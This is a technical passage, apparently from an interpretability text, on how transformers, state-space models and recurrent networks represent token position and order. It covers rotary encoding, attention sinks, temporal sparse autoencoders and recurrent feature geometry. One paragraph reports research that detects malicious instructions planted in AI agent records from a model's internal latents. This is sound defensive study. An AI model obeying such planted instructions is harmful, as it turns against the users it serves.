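A dictionary of single-position vectors can contain "yellow" and "banana", but those entries are the same for both kinds of head. The heads differ in $Q^\top K$, which relates one entry to the other. After a head writes its result, an ordinary latent at the later position can record that the statement is plausible, but it doesn't identify the earlier position or the match that produced the result. A description of an attention feature needs to specify what must be present at each of two positions and what moves between them.

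## Position and order: features that depend on where a token stands

An attention head can attend to the previous word only if its queries and keys carry information about order. Attention doesn't supply this information by itself. If nothing marks the positions and every token can attend to every other, shuffling the words of a sentence just shuffles the output vectors in the same way. Architectures get information about order in different ways, and the method affects which positional features they can form.

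### Four sources of order

GPT-2 adds a learned vector $p_t$ for each position to the vector $e_t$ for the token there. A first-layer attention score then has four parts (ignoring normalisation):

$$(e_t + p_t)^\top Q^\top K\,(e_s + p_s) = e_t^\top Q^\top K e_s + e_t^\top Q^\top K p_s + p_t^\top Q^\top K e_s + p_t^\top Q^\top K p_s .$$

The last part depends only on the two positions. If it is large whenever $s = t-1$, the head can attend to the previous token whatever the words are.

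A language model can also represent word order without position vectors, because its causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. In "dog bites man." and "man bites dog.", the full stop has the same vector after one layer, since it attends to the same set of words. But the vector for "bites" differs, because the only earlier word it can attend to is "dog" in the first sentence and "man" in the second. In the second layer, the full stop can attend to "bites", so its own vector can differ too. The mask can also provide absolute position. If every text opens with a special token and a head spreads its attention evenly, that token gets a weight of $1/t$ at position $t$.

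Recurrent layers are sensitive to order because they process tokens one at a time. In a state-space layer with a constant decay of 0.9 per token, a token's contribution falls to 35% after ten more tokens. Mamba computes the decay as $\exp(\Delta A)$, where the step size $\Delta$ depends on the current token. With $A = -1$, a token with $\Delta = 0.1$ preserves 90% of the state and one with $\Delta = 2$ preserves 14%. The strength of a token's contribution therefore depends on which tokens follow it as well as how many. Convolutional filters have a separate weight for each position in their window, and can detect absolute position through padding.

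### Rotary encoding and the planes inside a head

Rotary encoding, which the Llama models use, marks position by rotation. As *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains, it divides queries and keys into two-dimensional planes and rotates the vector in each plane according to the token's position. Let $R(\alpha)$ be a rotation by angle $\alpha$, and let $\theta$ be the angle per token in one plane. The plane's part of the score is

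$$\left(R(t\theta)\,q\right)\cdot\left(R(s\theta)\,k\right) = q \cdot R\left((s-t)\theta\right)k ,$$

because turning both vectors back by $t\theta$ doesn't change their dot product. For given $q$ and $k$, only the distance $s-t$ matters. With $\theta = 30°$ and $q = k = (1,0)$, a token at position 5 gives the token at position 3 a score of $\cos 60° = 0.5$, and positions 105 and 103 give the same score.

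Planes turn at different speeds. A plane that turns by a hundredth of a degree per token turns only 10 degrees over 1,000 tokens, so it can match content at almost any distance. The plane in the example distinguishes a distance of two from a distance of three, but not from a distance of 14.

Rotary encoding also removes most of a head's freedom to change coordinates. Without it, one can replace $Q$ with $MQ$ and $K$ with $M^{-\top}K$ for any invertible $M$. Let $R_\tau$ be the matrix that rotates every plane by its own angle for distance $\tau$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that the scores now stay the same only if

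$$M^\top R_\tau\, M^{-\top} = R_\tau \quad\text{for every distance } \tau ,$$

which means that $M^\top$ must commute with all the rotations. Within one plane, the only invertible matrices that do so are rotations combined with a uniform scaling. Nor can $M$ mix two planes that turn at different speeds. If all the speeds differ, $M$ consists of one scaled rotation per plane.

Otherwise, the scores can change. For example, the query $(1,0)$ and key $(2,1)$ have a score of 2. Doubling the query's first coordinate and halving the key's gives $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which also have a score of 2. But if the distance between the tokens rotates the key by 90 degrees, the original pair scores $-1$ and the altered pair scores $-2$.

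For a head with 64 coordinates, the number of free choices falls from 4,096 to 64, a reduction that *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) also derives. The planes are therefore privileged, although the axes within each plane are still arbitrary. The angle between two keys within one plane is meaningful, but the cosine similarity of two whole keys is not, because rescaling each plane separately can change it without affecting the model's output. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff, a method that uses cosine similarity to decide which stored keys to discard, could discard different keys in two models that compute the same function. They propose instead measuring how much attention scores change, on average, when one key replaces the other.

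The values gain no such structure. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that their freedom doesn't depend on how the model encodes position. Rotary encoding also complicates the search for attention features in $Q^\top K$. A rotary head has a separate matrix $Q^\top R_\tau K$ for every distance, so a set of singular vectors describes the head at only one distance.

### Whether position is a feature or a nuisance

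Position is a property of the input, so it is a feature wherever a network represents and uses it. The vision transformers that Mannes and colleagues studied do both, since moving the activity of their position latents between patches lowered classification accuracy. But position can also make activations harder to label by content, because it changes them.

One problem is that position may form a smooth curve, which a sparse dictionary cuts into pieces. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Priors in Time*. If the activations lie on a smooth surface and an autoencoder can use no more latents at once than the surface has dimensions, an accurate autoencoder must use different sets of latents for some neighbouring points.

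Suppose the position vectors lie on a circle of radius one and the dictionary can use only one latent at a time. An atom at an angle $\varphi$ from a position vector leaves an error of $\sin\varphi$. To keep every error below 0.1, every position vector must be within about 5.7 degrees of an atom, which takes 32 latents. If two latents can be active together, three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart are enough, because each point in the plane can be rebuilt from two of them. The number of positional latents therefore depends heavily on the dictionary's settings, even though the network has a single circular feature.

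A latent that fires only on the first token can be mistaken for one that detects a particular word. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, put every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text. Over 98% of the tokens produced massive activations (the extreme values seen earlier in outlier dimensions) there, but rarely did so at later positions. A latent that detects these values would fire on "The" at the start of many documents, and someone who looked only at those examples might label it a detector of "The". Replacing the first word would expose the mistake, because the latent would usually still fire.

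Content features can also vary in strength with the length of the text. If a head spreads its attention evenly, one French word among ten contributes a tenth of the head's output, and one among a hundred contributes a hundredth. A latent with a fixed threshold might therefore fire in the short text but not in the long one. It responds to the proportion of French words, but could be mistaken for a detector of French words near the beginning. One could check this by making the text longer without changing the proportion.

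In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured a related kind of drift in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a latent fired, the model's activations stayed unusually well aligned with its atom for a time that varied widely between latents. The alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in text made of sentences from unrelated documents, so the fading depends on more than the number of tokens that have passed.

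### Attention sinks as a way to do nothing

In many attention heads, the first token receives much of the attention regardless of what the token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It usually also has massive activations. These effects may represent something about the text, or they may provide something the architecture lacks.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, argue that attention sinks let a head switch off. Softmax weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token would improve the prediction, but a head can put most of that weight on the first token. If the first of ten tokens has a score of 5 and the other nine have scores of 0, the first gets 94% of the attention. When the first token's value vector is close to zero, attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

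In one experiment, small transformers learned to predict the next character in a sequence. Usually, the next character depended only on the current one. After any of three "trigger" characters (t, e and the space), the sequence repeated the character before the trigger. In a one-layer model, the MLP learned the ordinary transitions and the attention head learned the copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the previous character, and otherwise it attended mainly to the start token. Removing the head ruined the copying but left the ordinary predictions unchanged.

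Guo and colleagues' analysis of training in a simplified model explains how the sink forms. Because the start token has a small value vector, attending to it barely changes the output, so training raises its attention score. The extra attention pushes the value vector closer to zero. The score's advantage grows roughly as half the logarithm of training time. When they replaced softmax with ReLU, which lets all the attention weights be zero, the sink did not form. In three-layer models, switching from Adam to plain gradient descent removed the massive activations but left the sinks. They ran these two ablations only on the toy task.

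One attention head in Llama 2 7B puts most of its attention on the first token in Wikipedia text but not in computer code. Setting its output to zero made predictions much worse on code and barely affected them on Wikipedia. During the training of the language model OLMo-7B, attention to the sink tokens rose early and their value vectors then shrank, as the toy model predicts. OLMo has no special start token, so the first ordinary token becomes a sink.

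Sun and colleagues explain why the first position is so reliable. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map moves the token's vector towards a direction that an early MLP greatly amplifies. Normalisation then shrinks all but the few extreme coordinates, leaving nearly the same vector whatever the token was. Heads can learn to attend to this nearly constant vector, and a late layer cancels the extreme values.

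They also trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio below measures how common sinks are across heads.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Element-wise function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
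| Head dimension of 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

The second and third designs nearly eliminated the massive activations without reducing performance, but sinks remained common. This counts against the view in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) that massive activations drive sinks. Part of the paper's evidence is that the two appear in the same layers of six models, which would also happen if standard designs encouraged both without one causing the other.

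The most informative change was a gate that could turn down a head's output depending on the current token. It removed the sinks and the massive activations with little effect on perplexity, while gates that did not depend on the context left strong sinks. Heads apparently have little need for a sink when a gate can switch them off directly. Similarly, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts that massive activations did not form when researchers gave attention explicit learned biases.

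Being the first token is a property of the input that these models represent and use, so it technically counts as a feature. But the models use it mainly to obtain a constant, which a different design can supply or make unnecessary. A latent that detects the attention sink therefore reflects the architecture more than the text.

### Register-like tokens in vision transformers and vision Mambas

Vision transformers also have tokens with unusually large activations, but these may store information about the image. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the original claims that large models reuse patches with redundant content, such as plain background, to hold information about the whole image. According to those claims, the patches lose much of their local information, and adding a few empty tokens, called registers, to the input removes the effect.

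Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mamba-R*, found similar patches in Vision Mamba, even in its smallest version. By the 23rd layer, the average length of the outlier vectors was over 4,000, compared with less than 100 in early layers. Vision Mamba has no softmax, so the need for an attention sink can't explain them. The researchers classified images using different groups of patches:

| Patches used | ImageNet accuracy |
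|---|---|
| All | 81.1% |
| Longest 5% of vectors | 81.0% |
| Longest 20% | 81.1% |
| Remaining 80% | 79.3% |

The longest 5% alone matched the full set almost exactly, which suggests that they carry global information. But the remaining 80% did nearly as well, so most of that information is also available elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues then added 12 registers, spacing them evenly because a recurrent layer reads patches in order. The activation maps became cleaner, and accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.9%. They also based the final prediction on the registers and changed the training schedule, so the registers' storage role may not account for the whole gain.

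Long background vectors aren't always registers, however. Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, studied VMamba, another vision model with state-space layers. Its longest vectors also tend to lie in the background, but vector lengths form a smooth distribution with no separate group of outliers. Accuracy improved as the researchers included shorter vectors, the opposite of what one would expect if the longest ones held most of the global information. After scaling every vector to length one, they still classified images from single patches with 52.5% accuracy on average, so the vectors' directions carried much of the information. The background pattern also appeared when they retrained the model without the state-space scan. A long vector is therefore only a candidate register, and to count as one it must hold information about the rest of the image that other patches lack.

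### Why a standard dictionary ignores order

A standard sparse autoencoder would learn from the same activations in any order, because its loss treats each token separately. Lubana and colleagues express this as a proposition about probability. Let $z_t$ be the list of latent activities at position $t$, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the sparsity penalty. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable activities under the prior

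$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z_t)\right),$$

leaving out any further sparsity constraints, which also apply to each token separately. Since this is a product of identical terms, it treats the activities at different positions as independent draws from one distribution. It follows that the number of active latents has the same distribution at the beginning of a text as at the end.

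A latent for the topic of a document might be active on 100 tokens in a row. A penalty on total activity would be the same for this latent as for 100 unrelated latents that are each active once at the same strength. The loss therefore doesn't favor persistent latents, but it doesn't rule them out either, and Luo and colleagues found signs of persistence in standard autoencoders.

Real activations don't fit this prior. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position in two language models, and the number grew steadily through the text. The preceding 500 activations could also account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 random vectors would explain about 22% in a model like Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries.

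### Temporal Feature Analysis

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

$$x_t \approx D z^{\text{pred}}_t + D z^{\text{new}}_t ,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the atoms. An attention layer computes $z^{\text{pred}}_t$ by averaging codes from earlier tokens, using the current activation as its query. An ordinary sparse encoder then describes what is left. The sparsity penalty applies only to $z^{\text{new}}_t$, so the independence assumption now covers only the new information.

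On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as the best standard autoencoder. To see what each code captured, the researchers split the activations into slowly and quickly changing components with equal energy, then scored each component's similarity to each code from 0 to 1.

| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
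| Standard autoencoder (BatchTopK) | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes were much more alike for tokens in the same event than for tokens in different events. Standard codes generally showed little similarity in either case. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is unexpectedly a verb, the predictable codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, while standard codes followed the misleading one.

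Part of this smoothness comes from the method, because an average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly. A more demanding test used a random walk through a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words. Given enough of the walk as context, Gemma predicts neighbouring nodes. Replacing the last token's predictable code with that of another node changed the predictions as expected for four of nine nodes, while replacing other types of code did not produce such changes. This is modest evidence that the model uses the information in the predictable part.

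The method also has practical drawbacks. The predictable code is dense, so a short list of latents can't explain it. In Llama, the novel part sometimes dominated during training, and the method worked poorly in a deep layer. Lubana and colleagues suggest that such layers may discard context that isn't needed to predict the next token.

### Other dictionaries that use order

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) keep the sparse code but reserve 20% of the latents for high-level information. An extra loss term pushes these latents to have similar activations on adjacent tokens and different activations across texts. Without the second requirement, the latents could meet the first by never changing. Probes for the subject of exam questions did much better on these codes than on standard ones, while probes for parts of speech did as well or only slightly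 worse.

This design fixes in advance how many latents should change slowly. The Persistent Sparse Autoencoder of Luo and colleagues learns a separate rate $\lambda_j$ for each latent. If $a_{j,t}$ is the latent's new activity at position $t$, the decoder uses a weighted sum of all its activities so far, in which older ones count for less:

$$h_{j,t} = (1-\lambda_j) \sum_{s \le t} \lambda_j^{\,t-s}\, a_{j,s} .$$

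With $\lambda_j = 0$, this is an ordinary latent. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, an activity halves after about seven tokens, and with $\lambda_j = 0.99$, after about 69. The dictionary is a simple state-space layer with one decay rate per latent.

Most latents became fast during training. A probe that used only the slowest latents identified the current subject almost as well as a probe that used latents chosen using subject labels. The slow latents fired more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, and were harder to explain from the tokens where they fired. Reconstruction was about as good as with standard autoencoders. The method adds about 16,000 parameters, compared with about a billion for the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis.

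Luo and colleagues also ran Gemma-2-2B on records of AI agents that had encountered malicious instructions. Slow latents still indicated the instructions up to 350 tokens later, when fast and standard latents were near chance. But a slow latent carries its old activity forward by design, so it could preserve information that Gemma no longer represents. Interventions partly address this concern, because adding directions built from slow latents to Gemma's activations made the model more likely to output that an attack had occurred. These directions worked better than directions from standard latents at every distance.

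Both of these dictionaries still reconstruct one token at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) criticises temporal autoencoders for this and proposes working with chunks of text instead. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains on the average activation over a whole span, because latents for abstract concepts often fire at scattered tokens rather than neighbouring ones. Such a dictionary could have a latent for a reply written in French, even if no single token shows this clearly. But averaging discards the order of the tokens within the span, so the dictionary can't distinguish a reply that switches from French to English from one that switches from English to French, unless the model's activations already record the difference.

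## Recurrent networks: features that change direction as they age

A recurrent network carries information about earlier tokens only in its state, and each new token can change the direction that represents an earlier word. A transformer instead keeps a separate vector for every earlier token and can use any of them later.

### One input, several directions

This is easiest to see when the update is linear, $h_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t$. As in a state-space layer with constant matrices, the state is then a sum over past inputs:

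$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} W_h^{\,s}\, W_x\, x_{t-s} .$$

If each input is a single number, an input of age $s$ (one that arrived $s$ steps ago) lies along the vector $w_s = W_h^{\,s} W_x$.

Suppose $W_h$ rotates the state by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.9, and a French word adds $(1, 0)$ to the state.

| Age of the word | Its trace in the state |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0.9) |
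| 2 | (−0.81, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −0.73) |
| 4 | (0.66, 0) |

The latents of a sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so a dictionary fitted to these states could contain four latents for one property. At age four, the trace points in its first direction again, with 66% of its original strength. A latent for that direction would respond the same way to a weak French word now and a strong one four steps ago.

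A large enough state can avoid such overlaps. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network whose state has a separate block for each step of the sequence. Each update moves the contents of every block down one place, and new input enters only the top block. This keeps inputs of different ages separate, but the size of the state must grow in proportion to the number of steps it covers.

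### The property, the property at an age, or the path

The feature in this example could be the property "French word", with age as a parameter of that single feature, like the angle of a curve in an image network. It could also be "French word three steps ago", which is also a property of the input, or the whole path through the state.

The path is the most compact description, because the starting vector and $W_h$ determine all of it. In the relation $w_{s+1} = W_h w_s$, $W_h$ plays the same role as the rotation matrix in Erdogan and Lucic's equivariant autoencoder, except that it comes from the network's weights. But the state never contains a whole path, only one point on it for each word the network has read.

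How later layers use the state can settle whether to count one feature or several. It makes sense to count a separate feature for each age if those layers treat the ages differently, but one feature is enough if they treat all ages alike. For example, a readout that points along $(0, -1)$ and ignores negative values responds to a French word at age three but not at ages zero, one, two or four. No single weighted sum could detect the word at all of the first four ages, because the traces at ages zero and two point in opposite directions.

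### Temporal superposition

In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the network must output, at every step, the input from exactly $k$ steps earlier. It therefore has to keep each input at $k+1$ ages, from zero to $k$. With $d$ input properties, the state must distinguish $d(k+1)$ pairs of property and age, as Shi and colleagues point out. Temporal superposition occurs when a network represents an input at more ages than its state has dimensions, along overlapping directions.

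The overlap causes two kinds of error. Projection interference occurs when the readout responds to an input of the wrong age. In the example above, the readout along $(0, -1)$ should respond to an input of age three, but it also responds to one of age seven, at 66% of the strength. Composition interference occurs when the traces of several inputs add up to the trace of a different input. The traces of inputs at ages zero and two sum to $(0.19, 0)$, which is also the trace of a single input of strength 0.29 from four steps ago.

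Most of the experiments used one input, one output and a two-dimensional state. Let $r$ be the readout vector and $c_s = r \cdot w_s$ its response to an input of age $s$. The input is nonzero with probability $p$ at each step, independently of other steps, and its nonzero values have mean $\mu$ and mean square $\nu$. For a fully linear network, the expected squared error at any step after the first $k$ is

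$$\underbrace{p\nu\,(c_k-1)^2}_{\text{task error}} + \underbrace{p\nu\sum_{s\neq k}c_s^2}_{\text{projection interference}} - \underbrace{2p^2\mu^2\sum_{s\neq k}c_s}_{\text{mean correction}} + \underbrace{p^2\mu^2\sum_{s\neq s'}c_s\,c_{s'}}_{\text{composition interference}} .$$

The task error is zero when the readout returns the due input at full strength. The mean correction arises because the network has no constant term and can use stray responses to raise its output towards the average. It disappears if the readout includes a constant. The last term falls when some responses are positive and others negative, which favors directions that are spread out.

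When inputs are rare, the last two terms barely matter. If the nonzero values are uniform between 0 and 1 and $p = 0.01$, the coefficient $p\nu$ is about 0.0033, while $p^2\mu^2$ is 0.000025.

The formula closely matched the measured loss while a linear network learned a three-step delay. Early in training, the directions for all ages lined up with the readout. They then fanned out in order of age and formed a spiral that shrank towards zero, so old inputs gradually faded. When Sharma and colleagues searched systematically over two-dimensional linear networks, the best solution was always such a spiral.

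### The half-plane that a ReLU readout ignores

The geometry changes when a ReLU follows the readout, because inputs with a negative response no longer affect the output. If inputs are so rare that the state seldom holds two at once, the network can store inputs it doesn't need to output yet anywhere in the half-plane opposite the readout without causing interference.

A linear recurrence can use this space only roughly, because it rotates every input by the same angle at each step. The table shows the best of 100 networks for two delays. The angle is the total rotation between age zero and age $k$, and the factor is how much the state shrinks per step.

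| Steps without input | Angle, k = 3 | Factor, k = 3 | Angle, k = 7 | Factor, k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82° | 0.76 | 94° | 0.89 |
| 70% | 269° | 0.56 | 107° | 0.91 |
| 90% | 270° | 0.47 | 265° | 0.87 |
| 97% | 270° | 0.45 | 256° | 0.80 |
| 99% | 270° | 0.43 | 248° | 0.76 |

In a larger sweep at a delay of seven, the average angle of the best networks also jumped from about 90 to about 270 degrees as inputs became rarer. At 270 degrees, a new input can start at the edge of the free half-plane, cross it, and then turn another 90 degrees to reach the readout. For a delay of three, this is 90 degrees per step, as in the example of the French word. With the readout along $(0, -1)$, the responses at ages zero, one and two are zero, negative and zero.

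The smaller factor also makes sense because it reduces the unwanted response at age seven, which is 66% of the correct one with a factor of 0.9 but only 4% with 0.45. Without the ReLU, shrinking this fast would cause a large error, because a readout scaled to return the input of age three at full strength would respond to an input of age one with about −4.9 times its value.

That large negative response may also be why the strategy fails when inputs are frequent. If two equal inputs arrive two steps apart, the responses of 1 and −4.9 sum to a negative number, and the network outputs zero when the first input is due. Sharma and colleagues suspect that such cancellation keeps networks out of the free half-plane on dense data.

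They also trained networks with a ReLU inside the recurrence, which are not limited to equal rotations. On sparse data, the best of these networks placed all the waiting ages in the free half-plane. They could also forget an input abruptly, because once its trace has only negative entries, the ReLU sets them all to zero, leaving nothing at the next step. But in these networks, each age has a fixed direction only when the state holds one input at a time.

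### Remembering more features or remembering longer

Sharma and colleagues then gave five inputs of slightly different importance to the networks with a ReLU inside the recurrence. The state still had two dimensions.

| Delay | Inputs kept | Ages needed for each | Directions in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

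With no delay, the five inputs formed a pentagon, as in the feedforward models of Elhage and colleagues. As the delay grew, the network dropped the less important inputs completely. Keeping an input for only part of the delay does not help, because the network must output it at the end. So if a search fails to find a feature in a recurrent state, the network may not have had room to keep it for as long as the task required.

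The trade-off also appeared in networks with larger states. With ten inputs and a delay of two, a network with a two-dimensional state represented two inputs well, while one with ten dimensions represented all ten with almost no interference. The larger network fitted 30 input-age pairs into its ten dimensions. In networks with 100 dimensions and 75 inputs, waiting inputs also had negative responses on average.

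These geometries are the best solutions, but training often doesn't find them. By rough criteria, only 8% to 54% of trained networks showed the expected arrangement, depending on the architecture, delay and sparsity. This is partly because gradient descent works poorly with two-dimensional states.

The spiral also depends on the delay being fixed. When Sharma and colleagues chose the delay at random and signalled it with a cue, many networks placed the ages of an input along a shrinking line instead of a spiral. The researchers call these results preliminary because two-dimensional networks can't perform the task perfectly.

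Assuming independent inputs is a further limit, because neighbouring words in a text are related. Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, solved a simpler case in which a linear network reads a sequence and gives one output at the end. Along each independent direction of the task, a single number $b$ multiplies the old state at every step. In one task, the network settled at $b = 0.6$ for uncorrelated inputs and at $b = 0.41$ when neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.3. When the correlation was 0.6, the network kept none of its old state ($b = 0$), because each input already contained enough information about the previous one.

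At a correlation of 0.9, $b$ settled at −0.5, so the trace of an input reversed direction at every step. As a result, the state tracked changes in the input instead of its level. The data, as well as the architecture and the task, can therefore affect how a feature's direction changes with age.

### Storing a sequence in layers, like an onion

The spirals still fit the idea that features are directions, as long as each age has its own direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks that don't fit this idea, because they store each token along the same direction wherever it occurs and mark its position by the magnitude along that direction.

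For example, suppose token a is $(1, 0)$, token b is $(0, 1)$, and the first, second and third tokens are scaled by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The scaled vectors for "aba" add up to $(1.01, 0.1)$. The first entry is much larger, so the first token is a. Subtracting $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0.01, 0.1)$, so the second token is b. Subtracting $(0, 0.1)$ leaves $(0.01, 0)$, so the third is a. The network can read each token only after subtracting the larger ones.

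No direction in this space represents "the second token is b". The second entry of the state takes these values:

| aaa | aab | aba | abb | baa | bab | bba | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The two entries always add up to 1.11, so any weighted sum that distinguishes the sequences puts them in this order or its reverse. The sequences with b in second place are the third, fourth, seventh and eighth, so no threshold separates them from the rest.

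Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which use a gate for each state entry to control how much new content replaces the old. The networks read up to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols and then had to repeat them, receiving each output as the next input. Networks with 48 to 1,024 state entries repeated 95% to 100% of test sequences perfectly.

To find out how the networks stored the sequence, the researchers edited the state to try to change chosen tokens. One edit assumed that each position has its own subspace and copied that subspace from the state for another sequence. Another did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The onion edit subtracted a learned vector for the old token and added one for the new token, both scaled according to position. The table shows how often the network then output exactly the intended sequence.

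| State size | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit also works on the largest networks, which do have a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses magnitudes. Csordás and colleagues think it works there because those networks also close their gates in order, which scaling can imitate. The argument that the small networks use magnitudes therefore depends on three other findings. The subspace edits failed almost completely on the small networks. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually and together, as an onion code requires, whereas individual gates in a network with 1,024 entries closed sharply at different positions.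 Probes that predicted all the tokens of a small network's sequence at once also failed, but probes that removed each token before decoding the next succeeded.

A small state favors the onion, which needs only 30 directions to store 30 symbols in nine positions. Giving each symbol a separate direction in each position would require 270, and the state has only 64 dimensions. The network's inputs also matter, because networks of the same size that didn't receive their own outputs as input stored the positions in separate subspaces, presumably because they had no way to peel off the layers.

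### How strong the counterexample is

Csordás and colleagues challenged the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith distinguishes the weak claim that some or many features are linear from the strong claim that all or nearly all are. Smith considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one much more speculative. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the onion code among the counterexamples to the strong claim, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation that holds in some settings. One counterexample refutes the claim that all features are linear, but it gives little evidence of how common exceptions are.

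A more general objection is that flexible nonlinear methods can succeed too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that interventions through a nonlinear map worked almost perfectly throughout a network's training, whereas the results of a linear map followed the network's performance more closely. The nonlinear map may therefore have learned part of the task itself. This objection matters less for the onion edit, which is far more constrained. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the parameters that control how the scale changes with position, accuracy on the networks with 64 entries fell from 87% to 21%.

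*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test outside random sequences. The test used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), another kind of gated recurrent network, that had learned to repeat 30,000 English words given as speech sounds. The first sound changed the network's state the most, and the changes became smaller through the word, as the onion account predicts. But the direction of the change caused by a given sound also depended on its position, with similar directions at neighbouring positions and directions nearly at right angles at distant ones.

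They therefore added a rotation that grows with position, which turns the onion into a spiral. For invented words, edits based on the spiral produced the intended sequence 72% of the time, compared with 63% for edits based on the onion. The gap was concentrated from the fourth sound onwards, where the magnitudes have become hard to tell apart. For real words, the scores were 93% and 90%. Editing a separate subspace for each position never worked for invented words.

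The gain came from combining the rotation with a steadily decaying scale. Adding the same rotation to the original onion formula, which also contains a term that grows with position, lowered accuracy slightly. Momeni and colleagues studied only one trained network, so the spiral may not be the usual solution either.

Both codes suit a network that recalls a sequence in order. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that an onion can't provide access to arbitrary positions and that they didn't look for one in transformers or state-space models. Still, the small GRUs represent and use "the second token is b" without a direction for it.

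### Single units, fixed points and line attractors

Earlier studies of recurrent networks often looked for features in single units, the individual entries of the state. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit, known as the sentiment neuron, tracked whether the review was positive or negative, and fixing its value changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. In 2019, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found one unit in an LSTM language model that stored whether a subject was singular and another that stored whether it was plural. Removing either made the model worse at choosing the right verb form when other words separated the subject from the verb.

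These studies explain one unit at a time. This works when the trace of an input stays on one coordinate axis, which gates make possible because they can keep a single entry unchanged for many steps. The largest GRUs of Csordás and colleagues do something similar when they freeze different entries for different positions. The method works less well when the trace rotates. In the French word example, the first entry of the state is 1, 0, −0.81, 0 and 0.66 at successive ages, which looks more like an oscillation than a stored property.

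Another tradition explains the network by the overall flow of its state. If $F$ is the update for a constant input, a fixed point is a state $h^*$ with $F(h^*) = h^*$. Near it, the update is approximately linear:

$$F(h^* + \delta) \approx h^* + J\delta ,$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of $F$ at $h^*$. A small disturbance $\delta$ becomes $J^s\delta$ after $s$ steps, so $J$ plays the part that $W_h$ played in the linear network.

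A line attractor is a line of fixed points towards which nearby states move. Suppose $J$ preserves the first coordinate and halves the second. If an input adds $(1, 1)$ to the state, its contribution becomes $(1, 0.5)$ after one step and $(1, 0.25)$ after two, so its direction gradually aligns with the line. In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues found approximate line attractors in recurrent networks trained to classify reviews, where the position along the line recorded the balance of positive and negative words so far. We can explain how such a network keeps this balance by describing the line and the movement along it, which may involve many units at once.

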